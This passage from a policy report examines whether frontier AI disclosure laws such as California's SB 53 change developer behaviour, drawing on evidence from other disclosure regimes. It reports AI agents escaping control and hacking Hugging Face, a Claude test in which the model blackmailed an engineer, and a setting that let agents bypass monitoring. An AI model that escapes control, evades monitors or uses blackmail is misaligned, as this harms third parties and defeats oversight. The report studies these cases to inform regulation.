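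The law may still have had an effect. A legal duty might have made OpenAI more willing to speak publicly about something it expected officials to learn anyway. California could also have passed confidential incident reports to federal officials without the public knowing, and the state's anonymized annual summary may not reveal whether those reports included one on the July attack.

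## Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Disclosure could change what companies do, and might make models safer, even if the public learns almost nothing from it and no member of Congress cites it. A developer that expects a rival, a reporter or a state prosecutor to read its account of a test has a reason to run the test properly. Researchers have found this effect in several other industries, although a reanalysis of the data did not support the best-known success. AI developers have also strengthened their safeguards in 2026, but it is hard to attribute this to the disclosure laws.

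### The action cycle

The standard account of how disclosure changes behaviour comes from *Full Disclosure* (2007), in which Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied rules on subjects from company accounts to restaurant kitchens. They describe an "action cycle":

1. People notice the information and understand it.
2. They make a different choice because of it.
3. The company notices that their choices have changed, and why.
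4. It improves, because improving costs less than losing customers.

A hygiene grade in a restaurant window suits this cycle well, because people see it just as they decide where to eat. Fung, Graham and Weil contrast it with the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced after September 11. When the alert level rose, people knew to worry, but not where the danger was or what to do about it.

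For frontier AI, the cycle breaks at the second step, because switching chatbots doesn't protect anyone from a cyberattack. Graham adds in a later essay on AI, *Disclosure Dilemmas*, that even when customers do switch, companies may lack the ability or the interest to reduce the risk. She also thinks disclosure rules need years or decades to work. The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 at first left out railroads and banks and didn't standardize reporting. They became stronger because investors found the data useful, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on it, and successive crises pushed Congress to act. On that timescale, one year is too soon to call SB 53 a failure.

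### Pressure that doesn't come from customers

A regulator can respond to a disclosure by questioning the company or proposing a stricter rule, even if the disclosure hasn't changed anyone's choices. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, notes that California's Department of Technology must review SB 53 every year and recommend updates. A developer that publishes a weak framework therefore risks encouraging a stricter law.

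Investors can raise a company's cost of capital, but until recently they had little information to act on. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) complained that OpenAI and Anthropic could raise vast sums without public filings, while listed companies disclosed "only platitudes" about AI. Since its share sale in November, Anthropic has had to report regularly to its shareholders, but those reports may also contain only platitudes about AI, given how general the warnings in its prospectus were.

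Courts can use one company's disclosure to judge another. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, though most tugs had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that voluntary safety standards for AI already matter in negligence law. By the same logic, if one developer describes an affordable safeguard in its framework, a victim's lawyer could ask why a rival didn't have it. Kierans and colleagues don't measure whether this legal argument has influenced any developer.

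A published framework gives employees a definite standard to hold their employer to. Under California's SB 53, they can report a breach of that law as well as a danger to the public, and they can recover their lawyers' fees if they win a retaliation case.

Compiling a disclosure can also inform the company's own managers. In 1988, the year before the US government first published factories' toxic emissions, Monsanto's chief executive, Richard Mahoney, saw his company's figures and promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. Connecticut's new S.B. 5 requires large frontier AI developers to send their officers and directors a summary of employees' anonymous reports of catastrophic risk every three months, according to Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*. Directors who receive these summaries will find it hard to claim later that they didn't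 know about the reported risks.

### Toxic releases

The emissions figures that alarmed Mahoney were for the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories had to report how much of each listed chemical they released, but the law didn't require them to release less. Reported releases nevertheless fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

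Investors seem to have helped reduce emissions. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

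It is much less certain that pollution fell as much as factories reported. Almost every large factory came under the rule at once, which left no good comparison group, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Factories also estimated their own releases. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the factories' reports with data from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large reductions companies had claimed.

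Reporting thresholds can also make releases appear to fall more than they did. Suppose a factory must report a chemical only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, its reported releases drop to zero, although its real releases have hardly changed. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this effect could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

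SB 53 also has thresholds. A developer could stay just below 10^26 training operations and publish nothing, and no one could tell from the public record whether it had dangerous models.

### Drinking water and mines

Better evidence comes from rules that applied to some organizations but not others. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give their customers a yearly report on water quality. Large suppliers must mail it to every customer, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), which followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Among suppliers that had to mail their reports, the rule reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

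This is the most encouraging result for frontier AI, because households can't easily change their water supplier either. But customers could complain, and managers may not have wanted to mail bad news to thousands of homes.

Even here, suppliers could improve their record without improving the water. A large supplier breaks the federal rule on coliform bacteria if more than 5% of its samples in a month test positive. If 3 of its 40 samples are positive, the rate is 7.5% and the supplier is in violation. If it then takes 20 more samples and all are clean, the rate falls to 3 in 60, or exactly 5%, and the supplier complies. In *Sampling Out* (2009), Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead found signs that suppliers in Massachusetts were taking extra samples for this purpose. An AI developer could improve its reported results in the same way if it can choose how many times to run a test and which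 runs to include.

Mine owners changed their behaviour when information that was already public became more prominent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records, which were already on a government website, in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), by Hans Christensen and colleagues, compared these mines with others. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% relative to the other mines, while productivity fell slightly. Share prices and investment funds' holdings also reacted to the disclosures, so the rule probably drew investors' attention to the safety records.

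The comparison is imperfect because Congress passed the rule months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people. A listed company owned that mine, so other listed owners may have felt more pressure than private ones even without the rule. Still, the result suggests that moving a safety finding from a system card to a financial report could affect what companies do, even if specialists already know about the finding.

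### Data breaches and restaurants

State laws that require companies to notify people of data breaches are closer to AI incident reporting. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after they adopted such laws, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Companies may have improved their security, or people who received notices may have protected their accounts, and the data can't easily separate the two effects. Someone who learns of an AI incident usually has no account to protect, so AI incident reporting would have to reduce harm mainly by changing what companies do.

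For years, restaurant grades were the favourite example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County introduced letter grades in 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the illness result with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The paper applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading and found the same apparent effect. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but there is no longer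 good evidence that they kept people out of hospital.

It would be easy to make a similar mistake with AI. If rogue agents cause fewer break-ins in 2027 than in 2026, supporters of New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, could credit the law even if the drop was only a return to normal after an unusually bad summer.

### What frontier AI has in common with these cases

The more convincing results come from disclosure rules on countable harms. Most of those rules also made companies easy to compare and gave the figures to someone with power over the companies.

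| Disclosure | Countable harm | Comparable across companies | Audience with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases | Pounds of each chemical | Yes, but self-reported | Investors, neighbours, regulators |
| Drinking water | Breaches of legal limits | Yes | Customers, state regulators |
| Mine safety | Citations and injuries | Yes, and inspectors issue the citations | Investors, inspectors |
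| Data breaches | Breaches and cases of identity theft | Partly | Customers, courts, attorneys general |
| Frontier AI | Break-ins and losses of control, but not a catastrophe that hasn't happened | No | Investors, corporate customers, attorneys general |

The strongest reason to expect frontier AI disclosures to change what companies do is their audience. A bank deciding whether to buy an AI system, or an attorney general deciding whether to sue, has far more influence over a developer than a member of the public choosing a chatbot.

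Disclosure is least useful for comparing companies. Developers choose their own tests and thresholds, and the number of incidents they report depends on how hard they look for them. Suppose one developer's models escape its control 100 times and it detects 80% of the escapes, while another's escape 300 times and it detects 20%. The first reports 80 incidents and the second only 60, so the more dangerous company looks safer. If the second company improved its monitoring and detected 60%, its count would triple to 180 with the same number of escapes. Pressure to reduce reported incidents could therefore discourage monitoring.

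The earlier cases also had known remedies. A water supplier can repair a filter, and a mine owner can support a roof. AI developers don't yet know how to make an advanced model reliably follow instructions, so pressure is more likely to make them delay a release or isolate a test than fix the model itself.

### What developers have changed since January

No published study seems to have measured SB 53's effect on developers, and such a study would be hard to do. Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 water suppliers and could compare those that had to mail their reports with those that didn't. But only a handful of developers meet California's thresholds, and most were already publishing system cards before the law required any disclosure.

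The first public test of the law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk on the company's scale. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the release with OpenAI's published framework. The framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

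OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and noted that a less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of independent work.

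An outside group could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise only because the company had published both the promise and the model's risk level. But the visible result was a dispute about wording. OpenAI didn't withdraw the model or, as far as Nolan reported, add the safeguards. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI changed more after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated testing environments and "significantly more" resources for stopping misbehaviour quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A spokesperson told CBS News that the company had also reviewed its models' past activity and notified affected organizations (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The review found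 that OpenAI's agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites.

These changes in safeguards followed an attack, worldwide publicity and the prospect of lawsuits, so OpenAI would probably have made most of them without SB 53. Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI did matter. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A legal duty to report incidents could not have revealed the loss of control any earlier, because OpenAI didn't know about it.

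### Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. Bonta also said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) that his office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. A subpoena only compels a company to provide information, but Bonta went further and sued on November 16.

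The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers dangers or obstructions that affect a whole community. He did not bring the case under SB 53's penalty clause. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

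The older laws may have been more useful. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, caps the fine under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, which is too little by itself to deter a rich company. A company earning revenue at Anthropic's October rate would save about $16 million by skipping a test if that avoided a delay costing 1% of one week's revenue.

The penalty in Bonta's case is smaller still, at $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). But Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could affect OpenAI's conduct far more than a fine. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for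 a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has been open about the incidents. The court has not yet decided the case.

The Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas in mid-October. The subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials would let the commission compare what the companies promised with what happened. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the commission's investigation the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. It also reports that Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states asking OpenAI about the attack. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from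 working on frontier models without outside oversight, as Tom's Hardware reported in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

All of this gives developers a strong reason to avoid another attack. But officials were reacting to the attack itself, which would have become public even without the new transparency laws. Disclosure's clearest contribution is that Bonta can use OpenAI's earlier assurances against the company.

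### How a false statement creates liability

The danger for a company is that its public statements will contradict what it tells regulators. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, illustrate this with a driverless car case. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators a full account, and the public learned what had happened after California suspended Cruise's permit.

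Investors sued. To win, they had to show that the public statements were false and that the companies knew it or were reckless about it, which lawyers call scienter. In March 2025 the judge compared the public statements with the regulatory record and decided the differences were enough for key claims to go ahead.

Confidential reports can therefore also affect what companies say in public. A company that publicly plays down an incident has to consider that a court might later compare its public account with the one it sent to California. The threat is limited because plaintiffs would first have to obtain the report. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 securities class actions related to AI in 2025, up from about seven in 2023, though most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

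The same case shows why lawyers might recommend vague language. Cruise's executives had called their cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4" autonomy. The judge dismissed the complaint about "fully driverless" because reasonable investors would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. "Level 4" has a technical definition in an industry standard, so the judge could check that claim, and the investors could sue over it.

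Courts often treat general statements about safety or responsible governance as "puffery", meaning praise too vague to mislead anyone. Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public and to watch for words such as "all", "every" and "fully" that turn a general message into a claim someone can test.

Applied to an AI developer, the advice would favour "we take a rigorous approach to testing" over "we test every model for biological risks before any employee uses it". Suppose the second statement has a 2% chance each year of proving false because somebody skips a test, and that the resulting lawsuits would cost $500 million. The statement then has an expected cost of

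0.02 × $500 million = $10 million a year

A company has reason to make a specific statement about its risks, rather than a vague one, only if customers, insurers or regulators will reward it enough to outweigh the drawbacks of making it. If they can't tell the two statements apart, or don't care, the vague one is better for the company but worse for everyone else.

Liability can also give companies a reason to be precise. Pao and colleagues also tell companies to record the evidence for a claim before making it and to use each term in the same sense everywhere, which would improve most system cards. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good records of how an operator manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. A developer that does test every model may therefore want to prove it, and the companies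 with the worst practices have the most reason to be vague.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that an unclear promise can protect the company that made it. OpenAI could contest the accusation because its framework could be read two ways, though there is no evidence that it left the wording loose on purpose. Lawyers who have drafted frameworks since then will have noticed that OpenAI's defence depended on this ambiguity, and that a clearer sentence might have cost the company $1 million.

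## Rules of form and content that fit how audiences react

Developers benefit from vague wording as long as they choose the words. A legislature could instead prescribe what a risk disclosure contains, who writes it, when it appears and how much each audience sees. Any of these rules can correct one bad audience reaction and provoke another. Most of the evidence about these rules comes from other fields, such as medicine and mortgages, and much of the rest is expert opinion.

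### A short summary with fixed headings

The simplest rule would require developers to begin every full report with a one-page summary under standard headings. The headings might cover what the testers looked for, what they found, how sure they are and what the company did next. The summary is for people who read only the first page, probably including most reporters. The experiments with impact cards and drug facts boxes suggest that a short standard format would help experts as well as the public.

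Fixed headings matter most when a developer has nothing to put under one of them. In the laboratory game described earlier, many people were not suspicious enough when they were sent no information. If the form has a compulsory line on biological weapons, a developer that ran no test has to print "not tested", so readers don't have to notice the gap themselves.

A summary can still mislead by leaving things out. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that there may be pressure to omit a near miss because it caused no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness. The rule could therefore require certain contents, such as the most worrying result for each danger. The summary also needs a word limit, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider are probably right that lawmakers would otherwise keep adding to what it must include.

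The first line of a disclosure should make clear whether the event was real or simulated. That wouldn't control how the press covers the event, but it might have prevented some of the confusion over Claude's blackmail of a fictional engineer.

### Test conditions, denominators and uncertainty

Rules could require developers that report a success rate to give the number of attempts, the tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and a plausible range for the rate. This would help readers who mistake a result from a contrived test for the rate in ordinary use. The earlier experiments suggest that people understand "3 of 10 attempts" better than "30%" and that a numerical range reduces trust only slightly.

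Denominators are easy to manipulate if a company can run a test repeatedly and choose which results to report. Suppose a model really succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that it succeeds no more than once in ten attempts is

0.7^10 + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9 ≈ 15%

If the company runs five separate batches of ten, the chance that at least one batch looks this good is

1 − (1 − 0.15)^5 ≈ 56%

The company could then publish "1 of 10 attempts", which would be true of that batch but very misleading about the model. The rule has to cover every attempt, including those the company abandoned, and require a reason for each exclusion.

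*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to calculate the probability of AI disasters. The experts pointed out that a calculation covers only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so its estimate of overall risk may be a lower bound. For example, if a developer puts the annual risk from three scenarios at 0.6%, and those scenarios account for a third of the danger, the total annual risk is 1.8%. Nobody knows the right fraction, but a reader who sees the list of scenarios at least knows that the estimate is incomplete.

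### Comparison with earlier models

Most people can't interpret a test result without something to compare it with. Rules could require developers to also run each test on their previous model and report how well people do with only the internet. Readers who think every AI system is moderately risky would then have a reason to worry more about the new model, or to worry less.

Small tests can make the comparison misleading. If the old model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the new one in 5 of 10, the new one looks much more dangerous. But if two equally capable models had eight successes between them, the new one would get five or more about a third of the time by luck.

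A company could also choose a flattering comparison. If each new model's success rate is 25% higher than the last one's, every release looks like a modest step, but after five releases the rate has tripled. A fixed reference point, such as an older model that stays in the table, would show the total increase.

Comparisons with rivals are also risky because a company can argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little danger if similar models are already available. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, notes that version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy required approval from its board or a separate oversight trust when a decision depended mainly on this kind of reasoning. A rule could require the developer to state the model's total risk before comparing it with rivals' models.

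### What can be done, and by whom

The meta-analysis of fear appeals found that frightening messages work better when they include efficacy information. For frontier AI, this would mean stating who can reduce the danger, what they have done and what they still have to do. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt and their plan for doing so, then report on their progress. Legislators could then ask why a company missed its own deadline, even if they can't judge a test of whether a model could help someone build biological weapons.

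Individuals can do little about these dangers, so requiring advice for every reader would produce useless instructions such as "stay vigilant" and might shift responsibility from the company to the public. The form should let companies write "individuals don't need to do anything" and, where it is true, "nobody has a reliable fix". Some readers may avoid the subject as a result, but giving them false hope would misinform them.

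Companies could also use this part of the form to reassure readers by listing safeguards without saying how well they work. The rule should therefore require them to include test results for those safeguards.

### An independent author

Readers who suspect that a warning is advertising, or that a reassurance is a cover-up, have more reason to believe someone with less to gain. Illinois will require an auditor to check compliance, but a law could also require an independent evaluator to write the summary.

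Two investigations by METR show what outsiders can find and what can stop them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally. According to Charnock and colleagues, the employee found that changing one setting could relabel an agent's activity and make it bypass the monitoring entirely. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI also had the right to redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the investigation.

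An evaluator's name on a report therefore guarantees little by itself. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and avoid payments that depend on the findings. They also discuss letting developers block publication while still disclosing that a review took place, which might persuade more developers to take part. But if four of ten reviews go badly and developers block three of those four, only one of the seven published reports (14%) will be bad, compared with 40% of all reviews.

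No one knows how much more the public would believe an independent author. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% thought outside audits before release would reduce it. The experts judged whether audits make models safer, not whether people trust the audits, and the survey assumed that competent regulators would oversee them. Few people have the skills for this work, so evaluators may hope for a job at the company they are evaluating. A waiting period before they can accept one would help.

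### Prompt notices and scheduled reports

People tend to be angry when they learn that a company hid something, so early notice of an incident should prevent some distrust. It also gives other companies time to protect themselves. Incident reporting got the most support in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, where 70% to 91% of experts agreed that it would reduce risk.

Prompt notices are often incomplete, and people who read nothing else get only bad news. Scheduled reports can add the good news and the task totals needed to calculate incident rates. Suppose a developer has 5 incidents in 1 million agent tasks one quarter and 8 in 4 million the next. Someone who counted notices would conclude that things were getting worse, although the rate had fallen from 5 per million to 2.

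Scheduled reports have the opposite weakness, since a company can prepare for them and a serious change may happen just after one comes out. Most of the experts at the workshop thought changes in the evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger a new risk assessment. Charnock and colleagues would combine the two approaches, with detailed public reports at least every three months and extra investigations after serious incidents.

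A law could require a short notice within days of an incident, listing what investigators don't yet know and giving a date for the next update. The company would have to publish that update even if it had nothing new to report, and display any correction as prominently as the original. Too many notices could make people stop paying attention, so trivial incidents belong in the quarterly report.

### What to withhold, and from whom

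A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. Jackson and colleagues found support at their workshop for sharing the main insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Kolt and colleagues also favour giving different information to different recipients. The division might look like this:

| Information | Public | Regulator | Trusted technical body |
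|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did, and how often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test conditions and their limits | In outline | Yes | Enough to repeat the test |
| Instructions or software flaws an attacker could reuse | Not while they are dangerous | If needed for a decision | Yes, under strict security |
| Other organizations affected | If people need to protect themselves | Yes | If needed for the analysis |
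| The reason for each omission | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This arrangement deals with a real danger, but it also gives companies an excuse to hide embarrassing facts. Samadi reports that OpenAI's framework allows it to redact or summarize material to protect either safety or its intellectual property. A reader who sees a redaction can't tell which reason applied. Amodei has proposed letting companies remove commercially sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This distinction could be hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding that would drive away a company's biggest customer is also commercially sensitive.

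Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator should state whether a redaction affects the report's conclusions. This seems the most useful protection, since it lets readers know whether the redacted material matters without seeing it. A fixed date for reviewing each redaction would also help. Security researchers often withhold the details of a software flaw until the owner has had time to repair it, and some redactions in AI risk reports could be lifted in the same way. But instructions for making a pathogen might have to stay secret indefinitely.

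Officials who receive the full version may do nothing with it. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report directly to government in particularly serious cases, if the company's managers and board have failed to act. They accept that this could make companies less willing to let evaluators in while doing so is voluntary, which is a reason to make it compulsory.

Companies may also fear that a candid report will be used against them in court. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that take part in a reporting scheme. Jackson and colleagues mention NASA's aviation safety system as a model, because it lets people report problems to someone other than the regulator. Too much protection would weaken cases like California's against OpenAI, which depends partly on what the company said and knew. The law could protect the act of reporting without protecting the conduct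 reported.

### Testing the form on readers

Officials can't tell whether a form works by reading it themselves, because they already know what it is supposed to mean. In the United States, companies that want to sell a drug without a prescription often have to test its label on consumers first. In the tests described in 2010 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), participants, including people who read poorly, look at the label and answer questions about imaginary patients, such as whether somebody with a certain condition should take the drug.

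People can understand a label and still use it incorrectly. The FDA refused to let Merck sell the cholesterol drug lovastatin without a prescription, partly because studies suggested that many customers would misjudge whether it was right for them. A comprehension test for AI risk should ask people to apply what they have read.

Mortgage forms are the best example of what testing can achieve. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo of the Federal Trade Commission tested the existing forms and a prototype on 819 recent borrowers. Borrowers answered 61% of the questions correctly with the old forms and 80% with the prototype. Half of those who used the old forms couldn't identify the loan amount.

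Testing can also stop a bad proposal. In an earlier experiment, Lacko and Pappalardo studied a proposal to make mortgage brokers disclose their pay. The disclosure led many people to choose the more expensive of two loans, apparently because the broker's fee distracted them from the total cost.

A test of an AI risk summary would measure several things:

1. Whether readers know if the event was real or simulated.
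2. Whether they can explain what the main number counts.
3. How likely they think the harm is, before and after reading.
4. Whether they can name something that the testers don't know.
5. Who they think should act, and how.
6. How afraid and how angry they feel, as separate questions.

Some participants should be journalists, who would write a headline from the summary, or legislative staff, who would write a two-sentence note for their boss. Other people would then read only the headline or the note and answer the same questions, which would show which facts had been lost. Researchers should also question everyone again two weeks later, since people may remember that a company was frank but forget the danger it disclosed.

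The estimates are the most important part. Suppose researchers try three forms on the invented example used throughout, in which 5% of models are dangerous, and different groups of readers see each kind of result:

| | Average estimate after a positive test | Average estimate after a negative test |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence warrants | 30% | 1% |
| Form A | 45% | 40% |
| Form B | 10% | 8% |
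| Form C | 35% | 5% |

Form A alarms readers and Form B keeps them calm, whatever the test found. Form C is best because its readers respond to the evidence. Polling people only on how worried they were after a positive test couldn't have distinguished Form A from Form C.

### What the First Amendment allows

A law that requires an American company to publish information regulates its speech, so the company can challenge the law in court. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain that the outcome often depends on which of three standards the judge applies.

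| Standard | What it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most rules that dictate what a speaker says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure reasonably relates to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

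The *Zauderer* standard comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that those clients might still owe court costs. Legislators would like AI disclosures to fall under this standard. The main questions are whether a risk is a fact and whether it is controversial.

Courts have disagreed about disclosures that stir emotion. In 2011 the FDA chose nine pictures for cigarette packets, including one of a man exhaling smoke through a hole in his throat. In *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected them as "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion". It refused to apply *Zauderer* and found too little evidence that the pictures would reduce smoking. It also objected to the telephone number on the packets, 1-800-QUIT-NOW, so efficacy information may be legally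 risky if it tells people what to do.

The FDA tried again in 2020 with realistic illustrations of particular diseases, and said it aimed to improve public understanding. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, applied *Zauderer* and upheld these warnings under the First Amendment. It held that a picture can be factual even if it provokes an emotional reaction. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but a Texas judge later postponed the warnings because of a separate question about the FDA's powers.

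Even the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would be a weak basis for requiring frightening images on a system card. Smoking demonstrably causes the diseases in the FDA's illustrations, whereas a picture of a pandemic caused by AI would show something that has never happened. A compulsory warning that AI "could end humanity" would have the same problem. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, and experts disagree much more about the risk of human extinction from AI.

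California's disclosure laws face a more immediate problem when they require companies to give opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they deal with hate speech, misinformation and similar subjects. It suggested that the state could make companies publish their existing policies, but not report on these politically charged categories. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) explains that in a November 9, 2026 ruling on California's climate laws, the same court let the state require companies to report their own emissions, but found that a compulsory report on climate-related financial risk was probably unconstitutional. The risk report would have forced companies to make subjective, forward-looking judgments about a contested political issue.

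For frontier AI, this would make it fairly safe to require companies to disclose the number of attempts, the test conditions and a dated list of incidents. Requiring a company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe would be much harder to defend. SB 53's requirement to summarize catastrophic-risk assessments falls in between. California could argue that the assessments concern the developer's own product and that the law doesn't require any particular conclusion. A developer could reply that predicting a catastrophe is as subjective as predicting the cost of climate change.

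A case about another law may help settle this. xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's law on training data, and on March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that the judge thought the law probably didn't violate the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold are more cautious, pointing out that he applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, a standard that is easier for the state to meet, left open whether the law demanded too much, and warned that xAI might still win later.

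xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit was the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court (Swift, 2026). The judges sounded sceptical of xAI at the November 18 hearing (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for xAI could also endanger SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. xAI has separately challenged Colorado's AI law, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

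Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to connect those facts to the product, and not to impose the government's view of a disputed issue. This advice mostly fits the evidence on readers, who also do better with counts and conditions than with adjectives. It conflicts with that evidence on interpretation, because readers need someone to explain what the facts mean. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak, but a state agency can publish its own explanation beside the company's figures.

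### A draft public summary

The following incident is invented. An AI agent escapes from a test at a company called Example Labs and enters the computers of Harbour Supplies, a wholesaler. SB 53 might not require a report, since nobody is hurt. An independent evaluator could write the public summary like this:

| Line of the summary | Reaction it is meant to prevent or allow |
|---|---|
| This was a real incident, not a simulation. On March 3 an AI agent left Example Labs' test network and entered a server at Harbour Supplies. | Prevents readers from confusing tests with events, and allows concern about a real break-in |
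| Nobody was hurt. The agent opened 2,000 customer records. Investigators found no sign that it copied them, but a fifth of the logs are missing. | Prevents people from imagining a worse event, or from taking "no sign" as proof |
| The agent escaped in 1 of 400 test runs. The true rate in this test could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1.4%. | Prevents readers from reacting to the possibility alone and ignoring how often it happened |
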